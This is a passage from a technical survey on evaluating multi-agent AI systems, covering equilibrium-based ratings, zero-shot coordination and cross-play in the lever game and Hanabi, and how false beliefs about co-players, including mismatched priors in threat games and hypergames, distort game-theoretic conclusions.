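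Adding a penalty, usually one that discourages concentrating probability on a few agents, can make the equilibrium unique. If the penalty is weak, small errors in the estimated preferences may change the winners, but a very strong penalty spreads the probability so evenly that every agent becomes a winner.

Data are also missing, because each person compares only a few agents in any one context. Filling the gaps with a model's predictions alone can introduce errors into the equilibrium. Ma and colleagues correct the predictions using the comparisons people made, giving extra weight to those that were unlikely to be shown. They prove that small errors in the prediction model then have only a second-order effect on the result. The proof assumes that every relevant comparison had some chance of being shown, and that the choice of which comparisons to show depended only on information in the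 data. Their contexts also describe the work to be done, whereas the three-agent problem depends on who the partner is.

### Comparing the methods

Each of the three agents comes first under at least one method: C under deviation ratings, A under payoff ratings, and B under both α-Rank with a large $\alpha$ and the vote with one ballot per partner. The methods differ mainly in their assumptions about co-players.

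| Method | Games covered | Unique result? | Unchanged by copies? | Assumption about co-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation ratings | Any number of players, general-sum | Yes | Yes | They follow a shared device that makes leaving as costly as possible |
| Payoff ratings | Any number of players, general-sum | Yes, with maximum entropy | Not guaranteed | They follow the most even distribution within a chosen limit on gains |
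| α-Rank | Any number of players, general-sum | Yes, for each finite $\alpha$ | No | They copy successful agents and rarely try new ones |
| Maximal lotteries | Any data that rank agents by task | Not if votes tie | Yes for agents, no for tasks | None beyond the evaluator's choice and weighting of tasks or partners |
| Equilibria from rankings | Any number of players who can rank their strategies | No | Depends on the voting rule | They play best responses as the voting rule defines them |
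| Context-dependent evaluation | A two-player zero-sum game for each context | Yes, for a given penalty | Not guaranteed | An imaginary rival evaluator picks agents from the same preference data |

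## What happens when separately trained agents follow different conventions?

Separately trained agents can fail badly together even when each scores almost perfectly with its training partner. In the three-agent game, A and B follow conflicting conventions because the example was built that way. Real agents often acquire their conventions through self-play, a standard training method in which one learning program controls every player and gradually comes to repeat the actions that earned a high reward.

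Suppose two robots approach each other and can avoid a crash if both swerve left or both swerve right. At first they swerve at random. If they happen to succeed slightly more often by swerving left, both learn to favour left, which makes left an even better response, until they always swerve left. Another training run can just as easily end with both robots swerving right. The robots in each run score perfectly with each other, but a robot from one run crashes into a robot from the other. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a similar example and note that robots from independent runs would crash half the time.

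The self-play score can't show how an agent will do with a partner that follows a different convention, because the partner in the test always comes from the same training run. This wasn't a concern in chess, Go or two-player poker, where equilibrium strategies are interchangeable.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard illustration. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they get 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. The players have no shared names for the levers, so they can't agree on "the first one".

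Self-play earns 1.0 by settling on one of the nine better levers, and it never chooses the 0.9 lever. Two agents from separate runs match only if both runs settled on the same lever, which happens one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if both pulled the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that both players can identify from the rules alone.

The selection rules don't pick the 0.9 lever either. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both leave the nine better levers tied. Maximum entropy has the players mix all ten, for an average payoff of 0.099. The logit path from uniform play treats the nine alike and ends with each player choosing among them at random, for an average payoff of 0.11. An evaluator who used this last equilibrium would give "always pull the 0.9 lever" a score of 0, because the players in it never pull that lever.

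That score would be correct if the co-player were a self-play agent. Pulling the 0.9 lever works only with a partner that reasons the same way. Hu and colleagues build that assumption into the problem they call zero-shot coordination, where agents must coordinate at their first meeting but their designers have trained both of them for such meetings. In the related problem of ad hoc teamwork, the agent has to work with whatever teammates it gets. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best zero-shot agent pulls the 0.9 lever, while the best ad hoc agent for a population of self-play partners would choose at random among the other nine. An evaluator therefore has to say which kind of partner the test represents.

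### The cross-play matrix

To measure the problem, an evaluator trains $S$ pairs of agents in separate runs and then swaps the partners. Let $X_{ij}$ be the average score when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. These numbers form the cross-play matrix. The self-play score is the average along its diagonal, and the cross-play score is the average of everything else:

$$\overline{SP}=\frac1S\sum_i X_{ii},\qquad \overline{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}X_{ij},\qquad \text{gap}=\overline{SP}-\overline{XP}.$$

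Suppose four self-play runs of the lever game settle on levers 3, 7, 7 and 2.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (lever 3)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (lever 7)** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (lever 7)** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Run 4 (lever 2)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The self-play score is 1, the cross-play score is 2/12 or about 0.17, and the gap is 0.83. Four runs that all chose the 0.9 lever would score 0.9 on both measures, with no gap. A zero gap doesn't by itself show that agents coordinate well, since agents that always fail also have a gap of zero.

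The matrix also shows which agents share a convention. Runs 2 and 3 score well together, so they share one. *ConventionPlay* (2026) identifies conventions by grouping agents in this way, and lets the groups overlap because an adaptable agent (such as C in the three-agent game) can follow more than one convention.

A cross-play matrix built from few training runs can be misleading. Four self-play agents would all settle on different levers 46% of the time, and their cross-play score would then be 0 instead of the long-run average of 0.11.

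### Training with a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, which changes the partner that an agent meets in training. It uses the symmetries of the game, meaning the ways of relabelling its actions, observations and states that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $J$ the average score, Other-Play looks for the pair of strategies

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

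where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's strategy after a random relabelling. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine better levers. If both agents learn to pull lever 3, relabelling sends the partner to any of the nine, and they average 0.11. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so relabelling leaves it alone and the agents get 0.9. In practice, the designer gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every training game and otherwise trains as usual. The designer has to know the symmetries beforehand.

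The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give a limited number of hints about colour or number and try to build five stacks of cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffled them. Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading learning method for Hanabi. They also tried adding an auxiliary task, in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable. For each method they trained 12 agents, using four network designs and three random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices).

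| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods perform equally well in self-play, but plain SAD almost always fails in cross-play. In one case, a SAD agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

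The auxiliary task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, and the best result came from using both. Other-Play removes conventions that depend on the names of the colours, but it can leave others in place. The worst partner among the Other-Play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are shuffled. Cross-play scores were almost perfect among the simplest networks and fell as the networks became more complicated. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of agents together, but this didn't produce high cross-play scores. In a small trial with people, the Other-Play agent did better than a self-play agent.

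### When Other-Play leaves a tie

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play was the best method designers could agree on, but their proof assumed that it always has a single best solution. Treutlein and colleagues showed that it can have several incompatible best solutions.

Treutlein and colleagues first turn the problem into a game between designers. Each designer receives the same task with its labels randomly changed, trains a pair of agents with some learning algorithm, and keeps one of them. The agents from different designers then play together, and every designer gets the agents' score. The researchers ask which algorithm to recommend to all the designers.

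The counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. Without shared labels they can only choose at random in round one, for an average of 0. If they match, they can both repeat that lever in round two or both switch to the other, and either plan earns 1. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Both plans therefore average 0.5 over the game, and no plan does better under Other-Play.

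An agent that repeats and an agent that switches average −0.5 together, because whenever they match in round one, they are certain to miss each other in round two. If half the training runs learn to repeat and half learn to switch, the average across runs is 0, no better than choosing at random throughout. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this, rather than imperfect training, may explain why Other-Play on its own still had a gap of more than 8 points in Hanabi.

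They added a tie-breaker to fix the method. Each designer trains up to 32 pairs with Other-Play, uses a neural network with fixed random weights to assign each pair a number, and keeps the pair with the highest number. If all designers use the same network, they make the same choice. The researchers proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaker is optimal in their game, and in two small experiments it came close to the best possible cross-play score.

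They still consider the repair unsatisfactory, because a shared random network is itself an arbitrary convention. A central authority might recommend one, or designers might favour the simpler plan, which here is to repeat. But sometimes no tie-breaker gives a sensible result. In another of their games, the two players have slightly different jobs, and Other-Play uses that difference to decide which of them should switch levers after a mismatch. "Player 1 switches" and "player 2 switches" are equally good, but if the players follow different plans, they either both switch or both stay, and fail to match again. Choosing at random would be safer for both, but it scores lower under Other-Play's objective, so Other-Play never learns it.

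Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the problem needed a new definition. They proposed one in which designers may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Is cross-play between seeds a sound test?

Most researchers test zero-shot methods by training one program several times with different seeds. Under the proposed definition, they should compare programs that different people wrote from the same description. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether varying only the seeds, which takes less work, gives the same results.

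They applied Other-Play to Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers had recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. To imitate independent developers, they made 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type, number of layers, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. They trained each with eight seeds, producing 176 policies (trained strategies). They discarded 11 implementations as incompetent because their average self-play scores were below 5. Among the remaining 11, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations.

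The difference of 0.04 is tiny, but the experiment could have missed a real gap of two or three tenths of a point, because the 95% confidence interval for the score within implementations runs from 4.61 to 5.17. One team also made all 22 versions by varying details of the same base algorithm, whereas independent developers might disagree about larger matters, such as which relabellings count as symmetries. All the surviving implementations used networks with memory, so the result doesn't cover pairings with agents that lack it. Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game, one base algorithm and one zero-shot method.

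Wolski and colleagues' statistical advice applies more widely. Cross-play scores tend to form clusters, so an evaluator needs enough seeds to find every cluster. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. If every agent plays every other, at least one of those three appears in more than half of the pairings, which can make the whole implementation look bad. To estimate the uncertainty, Wolski and colleagues therefore used each seed in only one cross-seed pairing per implementation.

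Even a perfect result would apply only to developers who had agreed on a method. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes ordinary cross-play from inter-algorithm cross-play, in which the partners were trained with different methods. Inter-algorithm cross-play is closer to an open market, where companies rarely coordinate their training. Language models from different companies can also adopt incompatible roles, as Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT 5.2 did in a bridge-crossing game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026).

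### A large gap in Hanabi

Partners can also fail to coordinate because one reads more into the other's actions than the other intended. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) studies this in Hanabi using off-belief learning, a method that trains agents in levels. A level-1 agent learns to take hints literally, as if its partner had acted at random. Each higher level, up to level 5, learns to interpret actions as if an agent one level below had chosen them.

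Level 1 and level 2 together averaged 21.37 points. The score fell steadily as the partner's level rose, to 19.33 with level 5. Two copies of level 1 averaged 21.09, more than level 1 scored with level 3, 4 or 5, although those agents score higher in self-play.

The trouble comes mainly from colour hints. Level 5 treats a colour hint as a signal to play the card at once. In self-play its partner uses the same convention, so these plays fail only about 1% of the time. Level 1 doesn't use this convention, and when it gives the hint, level 5's plays fail 13.3% of the time. Level 2 relies on the convention less, and its plays fail 4.6% of the time with a level-1 partner.

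The distance between levels doesn't explain the fall by itself. In further tests with several versions of each agent, every pairing among levels 2 to 5 averaged between 22.84 and 23.80. Levels 2 and 5 do well together despite being three levels apart, while levels 1 and 3, only two apart, score less than two copies of level 1. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that each of the higher levels roughly keeps the conventions of the level below and adds more, so both partners can rely on the conventions they share. Because the lower level always moved first, the design can't separate any effect of moving first from the effect of level.

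A fall in score shows that partners misunderstood each other, but not which convention was responsible. To find out, Fukushima and Puphal calculate the chance that each played card would fail, given only the literal meaning of the hints and the visible cards, and subtract the actual failure rate. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 and 21.7 for level 5, and three quarters of the level 5 difference came from cards played immediately after a colour hint. The measure isn't conclusive, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also raises it.

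It also doesn't show how much the agents need a convention. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from responding immediately to colour hints, the agents often played the same cards a turn later, and their score fell by only 2 points, from 24.10 to 22.07. Forbidding them to play cards known only by colour lowered it by 5.8 points.

### Almost no gap in driving

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play. They trained a driving agent to imitate human drivers in one city, then adapted it to another by self-play in a simulator built from the second city's map. For transfers from Boston to Singapore, Singapore to Boston and Singapore to Pittsburgh, they ran the adaptation with five seeds and tested all 25 pairings at 48 stages of training in total. The average success rates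 in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than half a percentage point. At the most successful stage for Singapore, both were 94.3%.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the human driving data. Every run starts from an agent trained to imitate people, and a penalty discourages the new agent from abandoning actions the imitator would probably take. The runs therefore share a starting point and are penalized for moving away from it. This explanation is plausible, but they tested cross-play only for agents that had both the human starting point and the penalty, so we can't tell how large the gap would have been without them.

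The traffic may also have been too sparse for disagreements about who should give way to have much effect on the average. The median test scene in Singapore had three vehicles, and each was typically about 27 metres from its nearest neighbour. After adaptation, vehicles failed to reach their goals 7.7% of the time, but collisions were involved in only 0.7% of cases. In most of the other failures, the vehicle ran out of time.

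A small gap also doesn't mean the agents have no conventions, since they may all have learned the same ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other cars with recordings of human traffic, the agent's success rate fell. They think the agent had learned to merge and yield in ways that relied on other cars responding. But the recorded cars couldn't respond, so the success rate would probably have fallen somewhat even if the agent had driven exactly like a person.

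### What may explain the difference

Using the same training method isn't enough to prevent a gap. The SAD agents were all trained the same way and still averaged only 2.52 together. The gap depends more on whether the method leaves agents free to make arbitrary choices. Plain self-play in Hanabi does, because agents can come to give almost any hint almost any meaning. Other-Play removes some of that freedom, and the human data in the driving study probably does too.

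The kind of partner also matters. The agents in the Yokai and driving experiments shared a goal and a training method, and differed only in their seeds or technical details. The Hanabi levels, by contrast, were designed to interpret a partner's actions in different ways. A small gap between seeds therefore gives little assurance about a partner trained to interpret actions differently.

Misunderstandings also do more harm in some games than in others. A Hanabi player who misreads a hint can lose a card the team needs and one of its three lives, whereas two cars 27 metres apart may never need to coordinate. An evaluator could check how much an agent's score falls when its partner acts at random before treating a small gap as evidence of good coordination. If the score hardly falls, the test isn't measuring coordination.

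### Newer ways to avoid arbitrary conventions

Other-Play requires a list of the game's symmetries, and *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns this list from play. It also counts a relabelling as a symmetry if it preserves the average score of the agents' strategies, even if it changes some of the game's rules. With more symmetries, training can remove more arbitrary conventions, and the paper reports significantly better coordination than with the standard symmetries. The method considers only relabellings that match actions and observations one to one, and its success depends heavily on which strategies it learns the symmetries from.

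A simpler approach is to change an ordinary training setting. Many learning algorithms include a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which encourages exploration. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) finds that using a much larger bonus than usual, then always taking the most probable action after training, can greatly improve cross-play between seeds. With the larger bonus, an agent gives up more reward if it arbitrarily commits to one of several equivalent actions. The paper therefore recommends that researchers check cross-play as well as self-play when tuning settings.

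It acknowledges that the approach can't find the best solution in every game, and the approach probably fails in the lever game. With a large bonus, agents that start from uniform choice pull each of the nine better levers slightly more often than the 0.9 lever. If they then take their most probable action, they avoid the 0.9 lever, the only one they could both identify.

Sometimes the rules of a game don't make any option stand out for agents to coordinate on. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1.0, Other-Play could do no better than choosing at random, for an average reward of 0.1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lets agents find a reference point during the game by observing what their partner is attending to. In its introductory example, two separately trained agents must pick the same card, and each uses the other's attention to settle on one.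 This requires the agent to be able to observe its partner's attention. An evaluator can arrange that in a simulator but can't assume that another company's product allows it.

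## How do false beliefs about co-players distort a game-theoretic conclusion?

An agent that can't observe which convention its co-player follows has to act on an opponent model, a belief about how the co-player will behave. An evaluator also needs an opponent model to decide which co-players to include in the test. If the belief is false, a correctly calculated best response can still be a bad choice.

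### Five beliefs that can be false

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the methods that AI agents use to predict one another and lists what each method assumes. Some methods assume that co-players are rational, that their behaviour doesn't change, or that they belong to a known list of types. Game-theoretic analyses usually also assume that everyone starts from the same probabilities and sees the same game. Evaluators, like agents, can rely on any of these assumptions.

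| Belief about co-players | How an agent relies on it | How an evaluator relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| They are rational | Predicts their moves from their goals | Scores agents against an equilibrium |
| They don't change | Treats past behaviour as a forecast | Enters each co-player as one fixed program |
| They belong to a known list of types | Matches each co-player to a stored model | Tests with a fixed pool of partners |
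| They start from the same probabilities | Predicts how they will react to an offer or a threat | Computes an equilibrium with a common prior |
| They see the same game | Assumes they know the same moves and payoffs | Uses one payoff table for everybody |

Wrongly believing that a co-player is rational can lower a player's payoff even in a tiny game. In the two-by-two example from Shoham and colleagues, Column chooses Left because a rational Row would play Down. If Row plays Up anyway, Column gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have gotten from Right. Albrecht and Stone note that chess programs traditionally assumed a flawless opponent, and that researchers improved on this by exploiting real opponents' weaknesses.

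In fictitious play, a method from 1951, an agent assumes that its co-players don't change. It counts a co-player's past actions and treats the frequencies as the probabilities of the co-player's next action. If a partner in the three-agent game alternates between A and B, the agent estimates even odds and plays its best response, C, which averages 2.5. An agent that noticed the alternation could match it every time and average 3.5.

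A list of types lets an agent adapt quickly, because it only has to work out which stored model fits. But suppose the list contains only two types, one that uses A 90% of the time and one that uses A 60% of the time, with B otherwise, while the actual partner uses A only 10% of the time. If the agent starts with even odds and then sees one A and nine Bs, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 175,000 to 1 in favour of the 60% type. The agent is now almost certain of a false belief, so it chooses C and averages 2.1, when B would have averaged 2.7. Bayes' rule only compares the listed types with one another, so the agent never learns that both fit badly. Albrecht and Stone describe this as a general limitation of the approach. They also cite an experiment by Barrett and colleagues in which agents chasing a target on a grid did well without the true types on their lists, as long as the lists contained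 similar ones.

### What a wrong belief costs

If a share $p$ of partners in the three-agent game use A and the rest use B, the agents earn

$$u(A)=4p,\qquad u(B)=3(1-p),\qquad u(C)=2+p.$$

Suppose an agent believes that $p$ is 0.9 when it is really 0.1.

| | Expected payoff at $p=0.9$ | Actual payoff at $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| **B** | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| **C** | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The agent chooses A, expecting 3.6, and gets 0.4. The false belief lowers its payoff by 2.3, the difference between A and B at the true share. The gap between its expected and actual payoffs is larger, at 3.2, because no choice would have earned 3.6 with these partners.

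A smaller error about $p$ can cause a larger loss. A is the best choice whenever $p$ is above 2/3, so an agent that believes 0.9 loses nothing if the truth is 0.7. An agent that believes 0.7 when the truth is 0.6 loses 0.2, because C would have been better. An agent with some doubt can also avoid the worst result. If it gives a 70% chance to $p=0.9$ and a 30% chance to $p=0.1$, its average estimate is 0.66, which is just below 2/3 and makes C its best choice.

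The evaluator's error works differently. In the next table, one agent believes $p$ is 0.9 and uses A, while another believes it is 0.1 and uses B. The true share is still 0.1, so the right-hand column shows what the agents will earn in use.

| | Test in which 90% of partners use A | Test in which 10% of partners use A |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent that believes 90%** | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| **Agent that believes 10%** | 0.3 | 2.7 |

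An accurate test exposes the first agent's mistake, but an evaluator who shares the mistake gives that agent the highest possible score and rejects the agent with correct beliefs. This could easily happen if a developer uses the same assumptions about the market to train an agent and design its test.

### A threat carried out by mistake

When players have private information, the standard solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Let $\theta_i$ stand for what player $i$ privately knows, and let $\sigma_i(\theta_i)$ be what it does in that case. Every player must be playing a best response on average, given what it knows:

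$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}}p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,u_i\big(\sigma_i(\theta_i),\sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i});\theta\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{\theta_{-i}}p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,u_i\big(s_i',\sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i});\theta\big)$$

for every alternative $s_i'$. The distribution $p$ has no subscript for the player because everyone uses the same one. This is the common-prior assumption.

In the same post as his Chicken example, Clifton showed how dropping the assumption can lead to disaster. A threatener demands resources from a target, which can't tell whether the threatener is committed to carrying out its threat or is bluffing. Both sides do worst if the threatener carries it out. To replace Clifton's symbols with numbers, suppose the target loses 2 by yielding and 10 if the threatener carries out the threat. If the target puts the chance of commitment at $q$, its expected loss from refusing is $10q$,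 so it yields when $q$ is above 20%.

A committed threatener makes the threat only if it expects the target to yield. It therefore has to estimate $q$, and its estimate can be wrong.

| Target's belief $q$ | Threatener's estimate of $q$ | What a committed threatener does | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Threatens, and the target yields | 2 |
| 10% | 10% | Makes no threat | 0 |
| 30% | 10% | Makes no threat | 0 |
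| 10% | 30% | Threatens, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat | 10 |

Disaster can occur only if $q$ is below 20% and the threatener's estimate of $q is above 20%. With a common prior, the estimate equals $q$, so disaster never occurs.

The example depends on several simplifications. The target learns nothing from hearing the threat, which makes sense if a bluffer would make the same threat. If only committed threateners made threats, the target would know the threatener was committed and would yield. The threatener also treats its estimate as certain, and the players meet once, without negotiating or building a reputation.

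The threatener also has to know how much the target would lose by yielding. Suppose both sides put the chance of commitment at 30%, but one target in ten would lose 5 by yielding instead of 2. Those targets refuse, because they lose only 3 on average by refusing. A committed threatener that can't tell the targets apart may still find the threat worth making, and it then carries out one threat in ten. A common prior removes the harm from mismatched beliefs, but private information can still cause harm when everyone's probabilities are correct.

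Clifton doubted that AI agents from different developers would share a prior by default, because many priors may be reasonable, an agent's "beliefs" may be a complicated property of a neural network, and private information is hard to learn by observation. He suggested that developers could agree in advance on how their agents will form probabilities in high-stakes encounters. For example, they could agree on a formula that measures how well a probability fits the data both agents have seen, and have the agents use whichever probability fits best. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs wouldn't work, because the target of a threat has a reason to understate its belief. If the threatener reported 30% and the target claimed 0%, the agents would adopt 15% and the threat would no longer be worth making.

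### Is the prior the right thing to worry about?

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, questioned Clifton's framing in the comments. He preferred to say that an agent doesn't know who its partner is and can do arbitrarily badly if it guesses wrong. He argued that developers who could coordinate their agents' priors could just deploy one agent together. He also thought that results should be fairly good if even one agent knows its partner. The threat example supports this, since a threatener that knew the target's real belief wouldn't make the threat, and a target that knew the threatener was committed would yield.

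Clifton agreed that the problem is ignorance of the partner, but replied that developers can, in theory, arrange for their agents to know what matters about each other. Another commenter added that developers may be able to settle only a few points in advance, so two agents could know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate.

Shah also objected to the formal language because he thought that talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that work only for ideal agents, and he pointed out that the post proved no theorems. Clifton answered that there were theorems to prove about how to construct such equilibria, and that he expected the formalism to lead to useful methods, though he didn't yet call his own work practical. They agreed that the formal version is useful for showing that the problem remains even when everybody reasons by Bayes' rule.

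Shah had first argued that two agents, A and B, can't both have complete Bayesian beliefs about each other, since A's beliefs about B would have to include B's beliefs about A. He dropped this point after Michael Dennis, another commenter, described the usual solution, in which both agents have beliefs about a shared set of possible worlds, and each world includes both agents' states of mind. Clifton said that standard game theory also puts a common prior on those worlds, and someone has to choose it.

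Shah's description seems the better starting point for an evaluator because it also covers partners that don't reason by Bayes' rule. But in Clifton's example, the target still loses 10 even if it is right that 10% of threateners are committed. The false belief is the threatener's belief about the target. An evaluator who checked only whether the target's beliefs were accurate would miss this problem.

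### False beliefs that play never corrects

Some false beliefs last because nothing the players do tests them. Suppose two agents in the three-agent game have settled on B and earn 3 a round. Each would copy its partner's last choice, but each believes that its partner would stay with B no matter what. Each therefore expects to lose 3 in every round if it switches to A. In fact, the partner would follow after one round, and both would then earn 4. The first agent to switch would lose 3 once and gain 1 in every later round, a net gain with more than four rounds left to play. Because neither agent switches, neither learns that its belief is false.

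In a self-confirming equilibrium, a term Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, each player plays a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs match everything it observes. But the beliefs may be wrong about what co-players would do in situations that never arise. In a Nash equilibrium, however, each player's strategy must be a best response to the other players' actual strategies.

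An evaluator can't detect the missed gain from a record of play, because two agents that really would stay with B forever would leave exactly the same record. Those agents would have missed nothing, since either would lose 3 in every round by switching to A. To find the missed gain, the evaluator has to run one of the agents being evaluated with a partner that switches and watch how it reacts.

*Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) describes a similar problem for players who misunderstand the game itself. They have no reason to revise their mistaken views as long as each does what the others expect. Albrecht and Stone cite work by Nyarko and by Dekel and colleagues in which players with different priors also settle into a stable pattern that is an equilibrium only according to their own beliefs.

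### Players who see different games

A player may also be wrong about which moves exist or what the others want. Game theorists model this with a hypergame, which *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) defines as

$$H=(N,\{G_i\}_{i\in N}),\qquad G_i=(N_i,A_i,R_i).$$

$N$ is the set of players, and $G_i$ is the game as player $i$ sees it, with its own list of players $N_i$, actions $A_i$ and preferences $R_i$. The preferences are rankings of outcomes, so the model needs no numerical payoffs.

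In the survey's example, two players play rock-paper-scissors, but Column can't throw rock and Row doesn't know this. Row throws each option with equal probability and breaks even. If Row knew, it could randomly throw rock a third of the time and scissors the rest, and win an average of 1/3 per round whether Column threw paper or scissors. Row's false belief therefore spares Column the disadvantage of having fewer options.

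Leaving an option out of the model can do much more harm when the opponent has that option. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) recounts Peter Bennett's analysis of the fall of France in 1940. The French command saw a choice between reinforcing the Maginot line and reinforcing the north, but the main German attack came through the Ardennes, between the two. A commander with a poor prior, who gave an attack through the Ardennes a 1% chance, could raise that estimate as reports came in, but Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of something that isn't in the model.

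*Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception (Technical Report)* (2021) sets out the levels of hypergames. At level zero, every player sees the true game. At level one, at least one player misperceives the game and nobody realises. At level two, one player has noticed the misperception and can reason about the game its opponent thinks they are playing. This player can set a trap, but its actions may reveal the true game to its opponent, so the paper models how the opponent's view changes during play.

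Seeing different games doesn't always hurt the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Hypergame Rationalisability* constructs four level-one hypergames in which both players see versions of this game that give weight to the other's interests. In all four, the players favour mutual cooperation over the usual equilibrium of mutual defection. An evaluator who worked from the original payoffs would predict that both defect, and might dismiss their cooperation as irrational. The survey warns that a choice that looks irrational to an opponent may make sense in the game the player sees.

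The evaluator's payoff table is also only one view of the game. If a real bidder used a fraction missing from Wellman and colleagues' auction table, the evaluator would be as unprepared as a player who had never thought of that fraction.

### Can learning repair the beliefs?

Repeated play gives agents evidence about one another, and Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that this can be enough. Each player begins with a prior over the strategies that the others might use in the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to its current beliefs. A strategy here is a rule for reacting to any history of play, so a partner that learns and adapts still follows a single strategy. The prior must contain a "grain of truth". If $\mu$ is the true probability of a course of play and $P_i$ is the probability player $i$ gives it in advance, then for every event $E$

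$$\mu(E)>0\;\Rightarrow\;P_i(E)>0.$$

If no player rules out anything that can happen, the players' predictions of future play come arbitrarily close to the truth, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

The condition can be hard to meet. In papers from 1997 and 2005, Nachbar showed that players often can't both have such a prior and play best responses after every possible history. Matching pennies illustrates the difficulty. Suppose each player believes that the other follows one of a list of predictable patterns. Each then tries to detect the pattern and exploit it. But doing this means following a more complicated rule, which wasn't on the other's list. Adding that rule to both lists changes the best responses again.

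Norman (2022) found a way around the problem for many games by requiring players to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes. A preprint from March 2026 applies his approach to language models. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, considers agents that don't calculate an exact best response to all their beliefs. Instead, such an agent draws one hypothesis about its co-player at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays a best response to that. If it gives hypothesis $g$ the probability $p(g)$ and payoffs run from 0 to 1, it loses at most

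$$D=1-\sum_g p(g)^2$$

compared with a best response to its full beliefs. For an agent that is 90% sure of one hypothesis and gives another 10%, the limit is 0.18. It shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes certain. Kang calls agents "reasonably reasoning" if they update by Bayes' rule and eventually respond almost optimally to their beliefs, and proves that their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

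The proof needs strong assumptions. Each agent sees all past actions and chooses its hypotheses from a finite list that includes the co-player's true strategy. The evidence must eventually rule out every wrong hypothesis that would change the agent's best response. The theorem also requires that at least one player can commit to a single action and do at least as well as the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Matching pennies fails this condition because a player known to show heads loses 1 each round, while one who randomises breaks even. The three-agent game meets it because a player who commits to A gets 4 from a partner that responds well, and the lowest payoff the others could force on it is 1.6.

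Even then, agents need to be right only about what happens along the path of play. Kang says that disagreements can persist about situations that never arise. The two agents stuck on B therefore fit the theorem's conclusion. Their play matches a Nash equilibrium between agents that really would never leave B, although the two stuck agents are wrong about each other and would both gain by moving to A.

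### What the experiments tested

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, in five repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma, a game like Bach or Stravinsky, and a contest between shops over price promotions. Two fresh copies of the model played each other for at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs per game. The model chose its actions in one of three ways. It answered directly, predicted its co-player's next move and then responded, or picked a likely strategy for the co-player from a list. After the model picked a strategy, the system simulated several replies to it and used the best one.

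In the first experiment, Kang measured how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium of the single-round game or a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three methods scored 100% in every game, except that direct answers scored 0% in a game about selling goods of uncertain quality. The test was lenient, counting both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as success in the prisoner's dilemma.

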